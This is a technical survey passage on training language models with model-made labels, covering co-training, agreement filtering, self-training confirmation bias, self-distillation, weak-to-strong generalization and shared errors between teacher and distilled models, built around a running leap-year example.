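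So the theory gives much stronger support for a weak model learning from a strong one than for the reverse. Extra mistakes by the reviser don't help, because they raise the teacher's threshold by at least as much as they increase the disagreement.

The reviser can keep some independence from the teacher after distillation, because its pre-training or architecture may be different. Its task also differs if it checks a finished draft instead of answering from scratch. These differences help only if they make the reviser right where the teacher is wrong, and researchers have to measure how often that happens.

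### When agreement stops being evidence

Many developers use a simpler method than co-training and keep only the answers on which two models agree. Whether this helps also depends on how many mistakes they share. For the running example:

| Teacher's errors that the reviser repeats (of 100) | Questions on which they agree (of 1,000) | Share of agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 100% |
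| 30 (independent errors) | 660 | 95.5% |
| 75 | 750 | 90% |
| 100 | 800 | 87.5% |

The teacher's answers are 90% right before filtering. In the last row, the filter makes the data worse because it discards 200 right answers and keeps every wrong one.

To find the break-even point, suppose the reviser repeats *k* of the teacher's 100 errors. It makes 300 errors altogether, so 300 − *k* of them fall on questions that the teacher got right, and it agrees with the other 600 + *k* right answers. The filter improves the data only if it keeps a smaller share of the wrong answers than of the right ones:

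$$\frac{k}{100} < \frac{600+k}{900}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k < 75.$$

At exactly 75, the reviser agrees with three-quarters of the teacher's answers whether they are right or wrong. That is also the position of the closed-loop reviser that had only the teacher's bare answers to learn from, which is why its agreement carried no information. For two-choice questions in general, with error rates *e<sub>T</sub>* for the teacher and *e<sub>R</sub>* for the reviser, the break-even share of repeated errors is

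$$\frac{1-e_T-e_R}{1-2e_T}.$$

If the two models are equally accurate, this equals 1 and filtering by agreement can't reduce accuracy. Filtering becomes risky when the reviser is weaker, because a weaker reviser rejects many right answers.

A reviser could repeat the teacher's errors more faithfully than its right answers, because a wrong rule can be simpler than the correct one. For example, "divisible by four" is easier to learn than the full leap-year rule, and a small model might copy it perfectly while failing to learn many of the teacher's correct but obscure facts.

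If the reviser overwrites every answer instead of filtering, the overlap in errors doesn't change the total number of right answers. With full overlap, it fixes no wrong answers and breaks 200 right ones, which leaves 700 right, the same as with independent errors. A developer therefore can't judge from a reviser's standalone accuracy whether its agreement is informative.

When a question has many possible answers, agreement between two models is somewhat stronger evidence that they are right than the calculation implies, because two wrong models can give different answers. This doesn't hold if both have learned the same wrong answer, as they would have about February 1900.

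Low disagreement can also be misleading, because the two models may be making the same errors. *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) derives an error bound that supports training two models to agree. *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (Muslea, Minton and Knoblock, 2006) gives the intuition that if the views are independent, each model's error rate is at most the rate at which the two disagree. In the running example, models with independent errors disagree on 34% of questions, which is above the reviser's 30% error rate. But once the reviser repeats more than half of the teacher's errors, the disagreement rate falls below 30% and the limit no longer holds.

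Muslea and colleagues instead ask a person to settle disagreements. When two models give different answers, at least one must be wrong, so the person's answer always corrects at least one of them. If the models' errors were independent, a person who checked all 340 disagreements would find 70 of the teacher's mistakes. If the reviser shared all the teacher's errors, the person would check 200 disagreements and find the teacher right in every one.

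### How much does agreement help in practice?

Agreement between models can be a very effective way to filter out wrong labels. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of language models to check machine-made labels for online shopping products, and had experts audit the results. The panel agreed with 88.9% of the labels. An estimated 2.4% of those were wrong, compared with about 66.8% of the labels it disputed. Keeping only the agreed labels would therefore raise accuracy from 90.5% to about 97.6%.

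These figures also give the two rates in the break-even calculation. The panel accepted about 22% of the wrong labels and 96% of the right ones, so it was far from the point where agreement becomes useless. But *SynthAVE*'s other accuracy estimate, which treated every agreed label as correct, was about two points too high because it counted the accepted wrong labels as correct.

*Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) tested a case in which shared mistakes seemed likely, because a language model labelled documents in a network and could easily mislabel similar or linked documents in the same way. The researchers compared each document's label with the labels of these neighbours. On the CiteSeer dataset, neighbours' labels matched 79% of correct labels and 25% of wrong ones. On PubMed, the figures were 87% and 67%. Matching helped distinguish correct labels from wrong ones on every dataset tested,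 but on PubMed a filter based on it would still let through most of the mistakes.

### Two networks that filter or label for each other

Image researchers have tried to get the benefits of co-training without two separate views. *Co-teaching* (2018) trains two neural networks on the same images, some of which have wrong labels. Networks tend to learn clean, easy patterns before they memorise wrong labels, so a label that a network already predicts well is more likely to be right. Each network selects the examples with the lowest loss for the other to train on.

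The two networks start with different random weights and therefore make different mistakes at first. *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2019) found that the networks gradually converge, until each is in effect choosing its own training data. Their method, Co-teaching+, slows this convergence by discarding every example on which the networks agree and then exchanging the low-loss examples among the rest.

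Yu and colleagues compared the methods on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 training images, after corrupting some of the labels. In some runs the wrong labels were random, and in others they confused an image's class with a similar one. The figures are average test accuracies over the last ten rounds of training, in per cent:

| | 20% random errors | 50% random errors | 45% similar-class errors |
|---|---|---|---|
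| One network, all labels | 35.6 | 19.6 | 26.1 |
| One network, low-loss labels | 45.5 | 35.5 | 26.2 |
| Two networks, disagreements only | 36.3 | 22.6 | 26.1 |
| Co-teaching | 45.6 | 37.1 | 27.4 |
| Co-teaching+ | 47.7 | 41.2 | 26.5 |

With random errors, keeping the networks different helped, though most of the improvement came from choosing low-loss labels, which a single network can do. With systematic errors, no method did much better than ordinary training. Co-teaching+ beat the other filtering methods there on some smaller datasets, so two networks can sometimes cope with these errors. But a teacher's blind spots resemble the errors in the last column much more than those in the other two. All these methods also started from labels that neither network had made. The networks only had to decide which labels to trust, so the experiments test filtering rather than revision.

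In *CLS* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2022), two networks with the same design but different starting weights learned to classify small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, using 40 labelled images and about 50,000 unlabelled ones. Each network trained on its own pseudo-labels and on the other's most confident ones. Accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 88.3% for FixMatch, a leading method that uses one network.

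Much of this gain came from two other changes. Yao and colleagues also gave confident labels more weight and trained the networks on which classes an image did not belong to. With those changes alone, a single network reached 90.2%. Exchanging labels with a second network added the other 1.6 points, which is about the size of the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the exchange added 2.5 points with 400 labelled images.

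The networks' predictions grew more alike during training, although their weights stayed quite different. Accuracy also fell when Yao and colleagues gave each network's labels too much influence over the other. Starting from different random weights seems to give the networks a little independence, enough to correct some unstable mistakes, but it doesn't give either network knowledge that the other had no chance to learn.

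### Co-training a large language model with a small one

Lang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models*, came close to the full loop. Their large model was T0, with 3 billion parameters, and their small one was DeBERTa. T0 first labelled a set of examples. A filter kept the half whose labels looked most reliable, by checking whether each example had the same label as its 20 nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation. DeBERTa trained on those labels and relabelled the examples, and the same kind of filter picked its most reliable labels for T0 to train on. To limit the computation needed to train T0, they changed only a *soft prompt*, a short block of learned numbers placed in front of its input. They repeated the whole process for five rounds.

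In the terms used here, T0 was both teacher and successor, and DeBERTa was a reviser that had learned the task from the teacher's labels. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| | RTE | CB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 before co-training | 68.9 | 58.9 | 56.4 |
| T0 after co-training | 87.0 | 67.9 | 49.1 |
| DeBERTa after co-training | 86.3 | 67.9 | 48.9 |
| T0 trained on true labels | 90.6 | 80.4 | 86.9 |
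| DeBERTa trained on true labels | 93.3 | 95.2 | 86.1 |

On RTE, which tests whether one passage implies another, T0 gained 18 points from a co-training loop that used no true labels for the task, and finished close to the version trained on true labels. So a student can help improve its own teacher, at least at classification.

The last row suggests why. DeBERTa is much smaller than T0 but can learn RTE and CB better, so it was the weaker model only in size. It also brought knowledge of language from its own pre-training. The reliability filter helped too. The half of T0's RTE labels that it selected first was 90% accurate, compared with 68.9% for T0 overall. Lang and colleagues did not train T0 on its own selected labels without DeBERTa, so it's hard to say how much DeBERTa contributed. They also ran each T0 experiment only once.

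On CB, DeBERTa's first batch of selected labels was 98% accurate, even though the labels it had trained on were 89% accurate. But CB has only 250 training examples, and T0's soft prompt overfitted the 112 it received. T0's next labels were worse, DeBERTa learned from them, and the two models ended up making almost identical predictions.

On BoolQ, the loop made T0 worse than it was at the start. The labels barely met Blum and Mitchell's condition that *α* + *β* be less than 1. The total was 0.93 in the labels that DeBERTa selected after the first step and 0.98 in T0's next batch, compared with 0.21 for T0's initial labels on CB. In theory, two models with independent views could still learn from such labels if they had enormous amounts of data. With ordinary amounts, labels that are barely better than guessing leave the models with almost nothing to learn from except their own biases. In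 *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, a survey of the theory, Mey and Loog (2020) warn that this risk is general, because methods that learn from unlabelled data depend on assumptions about those data and can do worse than methods that ignore the data if the assumptions are false.

Lang and colleagues also used GPT-3 as the large model. They could not retrain it, so they trained only a small layer that adjusted and combined its answers. Accuracy on TREC, a test of sorting questions into six types, rose only from 77.2% to 78.3%, but DeBERTa corrected some of the errors in one type. In the second round, only 39% of the examples that GPT-3 and its added layer confidently assigned to that type belonged there. After DeBERTa trained on those labels, 58% of its own confident assignments to the type were right.

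### Later work with language models

More recent methods try to keep the models different. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) trains two small classifiers on a large model's pseudo-labels. One classifier gives ambiguous examples a high weight and the other gives them a low weight, so they learn different things from the same data. This keeps the classifiers different from each other, but both still depend on the large model for their labels.

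*Co-rewarding* (2025) rephrases each mathematics problem and uses the model's answers to each version as pseudo-labels for training on the other. Three methods that used only the model's own judgement of its answers collapsed during training on two datasets, MATH and DAPO-14k. Training across the two phrasings stayed stable on MATH but still collapsed on DAPO-14k. Adding the rephrased questions as ordinary extra data did not prevent collapse, so the exchange of pseudo-labels between versions contributed to the stability.

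Rephrasing a question can expose a mistake that depends on its wording, but not a wrong rule that the model applies under any wording, such as the teacher's leap-year rule. *Co-RL* (2026) instead uses a varied group of models, on the grounds that overly similar views mostly confirm each other's mistakes. A varied group is more likely to include a model that learned the century rule, unless every member learned about calendars from the same teacher.

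## Which errors does training on model-made labels remove, and which does it reinforce?

Training finds a pattern that fits most of the labels, so a wrong label that breaks the pattern may have little effect. A successor can therefore be more accurate than its training data, but it can also learn the same errors and become more confident in them. The outcome depends on how many labels are wrong and how those errors are distributed. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers that train on their own labels and from strong models that train on a weak model's labels, so it is relevant to the last step of the loop, where the successor learns from the reviser's output.

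### How a model grows surer of its mistakes

Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph of a cat a 0.7 probability of being a dog. In plain self-training, the developer takes "dog" as the pseudo-label and trains the model on it. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to "dog". It falls from 0.36 at *p* = 0.7 to 0.05 at *p* = 0.95. Let *z* be the model's raw score for "dog", before it converts its scores into probabilities. Then

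$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial z} = p - 1,$$

which is negative whenever *p* is below 1. Training moves against the gradient, so every pass over this photograph pushes the score for "dog" higher.

A common safeguard is to train only on pseudo-labels whose confidence is above a threshold, such as 0.95. This excludes the photograph at first. But if other mislabelled cats pass the threshold, training on them can raise the model's confidence in the photograph's wrong label above 0.95. From then on, the model trains on the photograph with that label. The correct label, "cat", cannot replace it because the model now gives "cat" a probability of at most 0.05.

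Using the model's full probabilities as the target, instead of a single label, only partly helps. If the target exactly matches the model's prediction, the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from the photograph. To make it learn, developers usually add a term that rewards concentrated predictions, which again pushes the probability of 0.7 towards 1.

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10. With plain pseudo-labelling, the network's certainty in its wrong predictions rose steeply during training. They tried two remedies. *Mixup* blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, so the network rarely trains on a completely certain target. The other remedy guarantees at least 16 truly labelled images in every batch of 100. The table gives the error rates on held-out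 images, in per cent:

| | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4 | 11.4 |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1 | 10.9 |
| Mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 |
| Both | 13.7 | 6.9 |

With 500 true labels, an ordinary batch contains about one truly labelled image. Repeating those images more often adds no new information, but it stops the pseudo-labels from swamping the true ones. How well the remedies worked also depended on the network. In a different network with 500 true labels, the combined remedies left an error rate of 29.5%, which fell to 10.9% only after Arazo and colleagues added random colour changes and randomly switched off parts of the network during training.

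Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, used true labels to correct the source of the pseudo-labels. One network, with parameters *θ<sub>T</sub>*, labels images, and a second, with parameters *θ<sub>S</sub>*, takes a training step on those labels:

$$\theta_S' = \theta_S - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_S} L_u(\theta_T,\theta_S).$$

Here *L<sub>u</sub>* is the second network's loss on the pseudo-labels and *η* is the step size. The method then measures the updated network's loss on images with true labels and adjusts *θ<sub>T</sub>* to reduce it. If a batch of pseudo-labels makes the second network worse at predicting the true labels, the first network becomes less likely to produce such pseudo-labels.

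With true labels for a tenth of the ImageNet photographs, this method reached 73.9% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for an earlier method it builds on. With all the true labels and a large set of unlabelled images, it reached 90.2%, a record at the time. Both this feedback and the guaranteed share of true labels need an external signal. Mixup would work in a closed loop, but it lowers the model's confidence without identifying which labels are wrong.

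### When correct neighbours outvote wrong labels

Self-training often improves a model anyway. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022; first released in 2020) gives conditions that guarantee an improvement. Its theorem uses a version of the expansion condition from co-training but allows some confident labels to be wrong.

Call two images neighbours if small permitted changes, such as a slight shift or crop, could turn them into the same image. The theorem makes three assumptions:

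- In every class, the share of wrong pseudo-labels is at most *ā*, and *ā* is below one-third.
- Within each class, any set of images no larger than that share has a neighbourhood at least *c̄* times its own size, or one that covers the whole class. The neighbourhood includes the set itself, and *c̄* is above 3.
- The permitted changes alter the true class of at most a small share *μ* of images.

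The new model minimises a weighted sum of two quantities: how often it disagrees with the pseudo-labels, and how often a permitted change to an image alters its answer. Let *c* be the smaller of *c̄* and 1/*ā*. The new model's error rate then satisfies

$$\mathrm{Err}(\text{new model}) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{Err}(\text{pseudo-labels}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

If 10% of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong, *c* is 6 and *μ* is negligible, the new model's error rate is at most 4%. At *c* = 3 the first fraction equals 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement.

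An example shows where the 4% comes from. A class has 1,000 images, 100 of them with wrong pseudo-labels, and the model always gives neighbours the same answer. If the model kept 30 of the wrong labels, those images would have a neighbourhood of at least 6 × 30 = 180 images. At most 100 of these have wrong pseudo-labels, so the model would have to contradict at least 80 correct ones. It would have a lower training loss if it corrected the 30 instead. The same is true for any number of wrong labels above 20, the point at which the two counts are equal (6 × 20 − 100 = 20). The model may also make up to 20 mistakes on images with correct pseudo-labels, which gives at most 40 errors in total, or 4% of the class.

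The argument does not hold when wrong labels fill a whole region, because the images or questions inside it have no correctly labelled neighbours. The teacher's leap-year error is an example, since the natural neighbours of a question about 1900 are other wordings of it, and the teacher gets those wrong too.

Widening the neighbourhoods doesn't necessarily help. If consecutive years counted as neighbours, 1900 would gain two correctly labelled neighbours, 1899 and 1901. But 1903 and 1904 would also become neighbours, although only 1904 is a leap year. About three-quarters of years are leap years or next to one, so *μ* would be so large that the bound would be useless.

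The theorem also describes an ideal model trained on the whole population of images. A real training set is sparse, and its images may have no close neighbours in it. Wei and colleagues tested whether such neighbours exist at all by searching all the images that a generator could produce. For typical misclassified images, they found correctly classified ones much closer than any in a training set of 100,000, which supports the assumption for images. The assumption may hold less well for factual questions, since a fact about one year or one chemical often has no closely related facts from which a model could infer it.

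### Voting and averaging

Averaging over repeated samples works in a similar way. Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions, and each sample is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority of five samples is right with probability

$$M(p) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

If *p* is 0.6, the majority is right 68% of the time. If *p* is 0.4, it is right only 32% of the time.

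Now take two large groups of questions, one for each value of *p*, and train a student on the majority answers. If the student learns to give right and wrong answers as often as they appear in its training data, its own samples are right 68% and 32% of the time. Repeating the process gives:

| | At the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions usually answered correctly | 60% | 68% | 81% | 95% |
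| Questions usually answered wrongly | 40% | 32% | 19% | 5% |

If the two groups are the same size, average accuracy stays at exactly 50%, but the share of questions on which all five samples agree rises from 9% to 78%. A developer who treated agreement as a sign of quality would think the model was improving quickly.

If 80% of the questions are in the first group, accuracy rises from 56% to 77%, even though the model gets much worse at the rest. Drawing more samples widens the gap between the groups. With 101 samples instead of five, a single vote is right about 98% of the time in the first group and 2% in the second.

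When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win the vote even if the model gives it less than half the time. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and six wrong answers come up 10% each, the right one will usually win. A systematic error here means that the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

Training can average over labels even when nobody takes a vote. In *self-distillation*, a new model of the same design trains on the old model's outputs. A simple case is ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. The labels can be split into independent components, and the fitted model keeps a share

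$$s_j = \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\kappa}$$

of component *j*. Here *λ<sub>j</sub>* measures how strongly the data vary in that direction, and *κ* is the strength of the penalty. If each new model trains on the last one's predictions for the same inputs, with the same penalty, the share remaining after *k* fits is *s<sub>j</sub>* to the power *k*. After three fits, a strong component with *s* = 0.95 keeps 86% of its size, while a weak one with *s* = 0.5 keeps 12.5%.

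Random label noise is spread over all the components, and the many weak ones lose most of their noise. A simple true pattern sits mostly in the strong components and survives. Wei and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Mobahi and colleagues that self-distillation strengthens this kind of smoothing in a broader class of models. But a simple wrong pattern can also survive, and a subtle true one can fade along with the noise. For example, smoothing preserves a rule like "every fourth year is a leap year" and removes a detail like the exception for 1900. Too many rounds also damage the main pattern, since a component with *s* = 0.95 keeps only 36% of its size after 20 fits.

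The penalty isn't essential. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study two linear models with the same features and the same training rule, which uses no penalty or early stopping. The first model learns from noisy true labels and then labels *m* new inputs for the second. If *m* is at least *p*, the number of coefficients to learn, the second model generally becomes an exact copy of the first. If *m* is smaller, the second model can reproduce only part of the first, and it becomes more accurate than the first if the missing part contained more noise than signal.

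Improvement can require an intermediate number of pseudo-labels, because too few lose the signal and too many pass on the noise. The range depends on the noise and on how the data vary. In some cases the student improves for any number of pseudo-labels *m* below *p*, and in others it improves only within two separate ranges of *m*. Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite experiments with language models in which adding more examples labelled by a weak model eventually eliminated the student's advantage over that model.

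### Strong models with weak supervisors

A strong model has another way to improve on its labels, because it already knows things that the weaker model doesn't. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much of this knowledge comes through. They trained a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on true labels. Their main measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

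$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model with true labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong model with true labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pre-training computation as the smallest. On 22 language classification tasks, large students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. But on chess puzzles, students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

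The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had finished one pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the recovery on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires true labels. Larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them.

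Burns and colleagues reduced the copying with an extra term in the loss. In simplified form, it is

$$L = \beta\,\mathrm{CE}(\text{weak label},\,\text{student}) + (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{CE}(\text{student's own top answer},\,\text{student}),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy and *β* sets the balance. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The second term is the same self-reinforcing loss that turned the cat into a dog. It helps here because a strong model's own answer is often better than the weak label. Where the strong model has a blind spot, the term strengthens the error.

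### The experiment with simulated errors

To find out which errors a student copies, Burns and colleagues created supervisors that made different kinds of mistakes. Each supervisor was a simple classifier that could use only some of the internal features a language model computes for science questions. The student could use all of the features, so it was able to imitate any supervisor exactly. It did imitate them, and it was not much more accurate than its labels.

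They then replaced these labels with true ones and flipped enough of them at random to give the same accuracy. The student trained on these labels became much more accurate than its training data. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student reached roughly the accuracy that supervisor had before the flips, which means it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

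Full language models behaved similarly. When Burns and colleagues put all the wrong labels on the longest questions, the students learned those errors much faster than a real supervisor's errors. In the most extreme test, the researchers wrote the weak model's answer into every question. Average recovery fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the extra confidence term. Copying had become so easy that the students learned little else. A reviser trained on revisions nearly identical to their drafts could also score well by copying the drafts.

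Burns and colleagues also tried two remedies suggested by the work on self-training. Keeping only the labels in which the supervisor was most confident helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. Training the student to give the same answer to differently worded versions of a question made no difference on the tasks they tried. The expansion theorem would predict this last result if the supervisor's errors mostly persist under rewording, though other explanations are possible.

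### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

A student that reproduced every weak label would be exactly as accurate as its supervisor, so it has to disagree with some labels to improve. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, build on earlier work by Charikar and others that relates the gain to this disagreement, called the *misfit*:

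$$\text{student error} \le \text{supervisor error} - \text{misfit} + \varepsilon.$$

The geometry is easiest to see with squared error. Suppose the truth is at the origin, and the supervisor's error is 4 units in a direction that the student can represent and 3 units in a perpendicular direction that it cannot. The supervisor's squared error is 16 + 9 = 25. The student fits the supervisor's labels as closely as it can, so it reproduces the 4-unit error but not the 3-unit error. Its squared error is 16, the misfit is 9, and the residual *ε* is zero.

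Disagreement alone doesn't guarantee improvement. A student that answered at random would have a large misfit, but *ε* would be large too. Earlier versions of the bound left *ε* mostly unexplained and required the student's possible predictions to form a convex set, which they generally don't in classification. Xu and colleagues remove that requirement and show that *ε* vanishes when the student matches the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have led to that same student.

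In that ideal case with squared error, the gain is the variance of the individual supervisors around their average. Mistakes that differ from one supervisor to another cancel out, but a mistake they all make remains in the average as bias, which this kind of training does not reduce.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea by training several weak supervisors on different parts of the data and averaging their labels. Averaging improved the students, mostly by reducing variance, but bias made up much more of the students' error than variance did. Larger students had less bias, presumably because they relied more on what they had learned in pre-training. A developer could likewise train several revisers on different samples of one teacher's answers and average their revisions. That should remove errors particular to one reviser, but not an error that all of them learned from the teacher.

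*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives another limit for simple networks in which the student is much wider than its supervisor, using an approximation that closely matches the paper's simulations. On a scale where a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1, the student's error can be no lower than the square of the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, for example, the student's could be 0.01 at best. To reach this limit, training has to stop after the student has learned the main pattern and before it has learned the supervisor's mistakes. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up reproducing the supervisor.

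### Why a different kind of student helps

Whether a student can copy an error depends on how it represents its inputs. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan illustrate this with film reviews in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). A crude rule labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if less often. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule perfectly, including its mistakes. The mistakes are harder to fit for a student that uses a language model's representation of the whole review, because a mislabelled review resembles many correctly labelled ones.

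Their correction theorem makes this precise. Let *α* be the share of wrong labels within a class, and *c* an expansion factor that measures how well the correctly labelled examples connect to the wrongly labelled ones. For text, the connections are paraphrases. Let *r* be the share of examples that have a neighbour to which the student gives a different answer. If the expansion condition holds for the sets of examples that the student could get right, and the student fits the labels reasonably well, then

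$$\text{true error} \le \text{disagreement with labels} + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,r.$$

For a student that always treats neighbours alike, *r* is zero. Such a student is certain to be more accurate than its labels if it disagrees with fewer than 1.5*cα* of them. Lang and colleagues estimated these quantities for the film reviews, giving the student's worst results from five runs:

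| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels from the rule | 11% | 33% |
| Estimated expansion, *c* | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Disagreement that guarantees improvement | below 14% | below 25% |
| Student's disagreement with the labels | 12% | 29% |
| Student's true error | 4% | 35% |

The third row applies the simplified condition to their figures. The student corrected most of the wrong labels on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. The same student can therefore remove errors in one class and keep them in another. The estimates of *c* are rough because finding the set with the worst expansion would take too much computation.

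Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse the similarity between the two models' representations. Their analysis assumes that both models can learn the truth and that the supervisor's errors come from noise in a small labelled dataset. The student inherits this noise only through features it shares with the supervisor. Suppose each model has ten feature dimensions, and the two share the one that encodes the task. With plenty of pseudo-labels, the student's error is a tenth of the supervisor's if the other nine dimensions are unrelated, and equal to the supervisor's if all nine are the same. This extends a 2025 result by Dong and colleagues, who also found larger gains when the models were less similar.

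The gain can disappear when the two models learn from different mixtures of examples. Suppose most pictures of cows show a pasture and a minority show another background. If 40% of the supervisor's training pictures have unusual backgrounds but only 10% of the pictures it labels do, the student can end up worse than the supervisor, however many pseudo-labels it receives. In experiments on four image datasets, the average gain shrank as the two proportions moved apart, even when the supervisor learned from unbalanced data and the unlabelled data became more balanced. A reviser that learned from one mix of questions and then edits another could cause a similar problem.

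Liu and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss function less sensitive to wrong labels. Accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. Here too, the student's confidence in its own answers helped, and the student was stronger than the source of its labels.

### When the supervisor learned from the student

In these weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor learned from true labels or followed a human-written rule. A distilled reviser instead learned from the teacher, and the successor is often the teacher itself. None of the experiments tested this arrangement, but their results suggest how it would affect different kinds of error.

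When the reviser leaves an inherited error uncorrected, the successor already gives that wrong answer, so training on it does little except raise the successor's confidence. On these questions, the process amounts to the teacher pseudo-labeling its own data.

The successor is more likely to reject errors that the reviser introduced, especially if they are scattered. In the running example, suppose the reviser replaces every draft with its own answer, and training removes every error that only one of the two models makes. If the two models' errors are independent, they have 30 in common, and the successor gets 970 of the 1,000 questions right. If the reviser repeats all 100 of the teacher's errors, the successor gets 900 right, the same as the teacher. These are best cases, because the data doesn't indicate which model is right when they disagree.

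The confidence term that worked well for Burns and colleagues would make the successor favour its own answers. This usually helps, because the teacher is right in most of its disagreements with the reviser. But a successor that always kept its own answers would also reject all of the reviser's corrections. To do better, it has to accept the corrections and reject the reviser's mistakes, which it can learn to do in training if the corrections follow a consistent pattern and the mistakes don't.

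A few isolated corrections will probably be lost, because training treats a rare right answer among many wrong ones as noise. Suppose the data contain 100 differently worded questions about the length of February 1900, and the successor treats all the wordings alike. If the reviser corrects only 30 of the answers, the successor will keep the error, because the other 70 are still wrong. If the reviser corrects 70, the successor will learn the right answer, although one that initially gives the wrong answer a high probability may need more than a bare majority of corrected answers.

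## How far do a teacher and its distilled students share blind spots?

The more of the teacher's mistakes a reviser repeats, the fewer it can correct, and the weaker its agreement is as evidence that the teacher is right. Several large studies measure how often language models make the same mistakes, but none gives separate figures for a teacher and its own student. Other experiments show what a model picks up by training on another's outputs, but they mostly track preferences and quirks rather than factual errors.

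### Measuring shared error

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure, *error consistency*, which allows for this. Let *c*<sub>obs</sub> be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂ and their errors are independent, the expected share is

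$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2),$$

and error consistency is the excess over this, as a fraction of the largest excess possible:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

In the running example, *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.66. Error consistency is 0 if the reviser repeats 30 of the teacher's errors, 0.26 if it repeats 75, and 0.41 if it repeats all 100. The score can't reach 1, because the reviser makes 200 more errors than the teacher. A weak reviser can therefore get only a moderate score even when it repeats all of its teacher's errors.

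Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident the models are. Goel and colleagues correct both faults in a measure they call CAPA. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each drew an answer at random from its own probabilities. CAPA puts the average of these sums in place of *c*<sub>obs</sub>. For questions with *m* options, the expected agreement becomes

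$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1},$$

where *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The second term assumes that independent models spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options. Real questions often have one especially tempting wrong option, so two models can get a high score because they fell for the same trap, even if neither learned from the other.

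*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both get wrong. This separates the choice of wrong answer from the number of errors, but it doesn't show whether the models tend to miss the same questions. The rate is always 100% on yes-or-no questions because they have only one wrong answer.

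### Company, architecture and capability

Kim and colleagues applied their measure to two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, run by the company Hugging Face and by Stanford University (HELM). They then used regression to estimate how much each shared characteristic adds to the rate of matching wrong answers, in percentage points:

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
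| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Matching wrong answers expected by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Matching wrong answers observed | 42.3% | 60% |
| Effect of same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Effect of same base architecture | +7.6 | not available |
| Effect of both models being more accurate | +5.0 | +13.5 |

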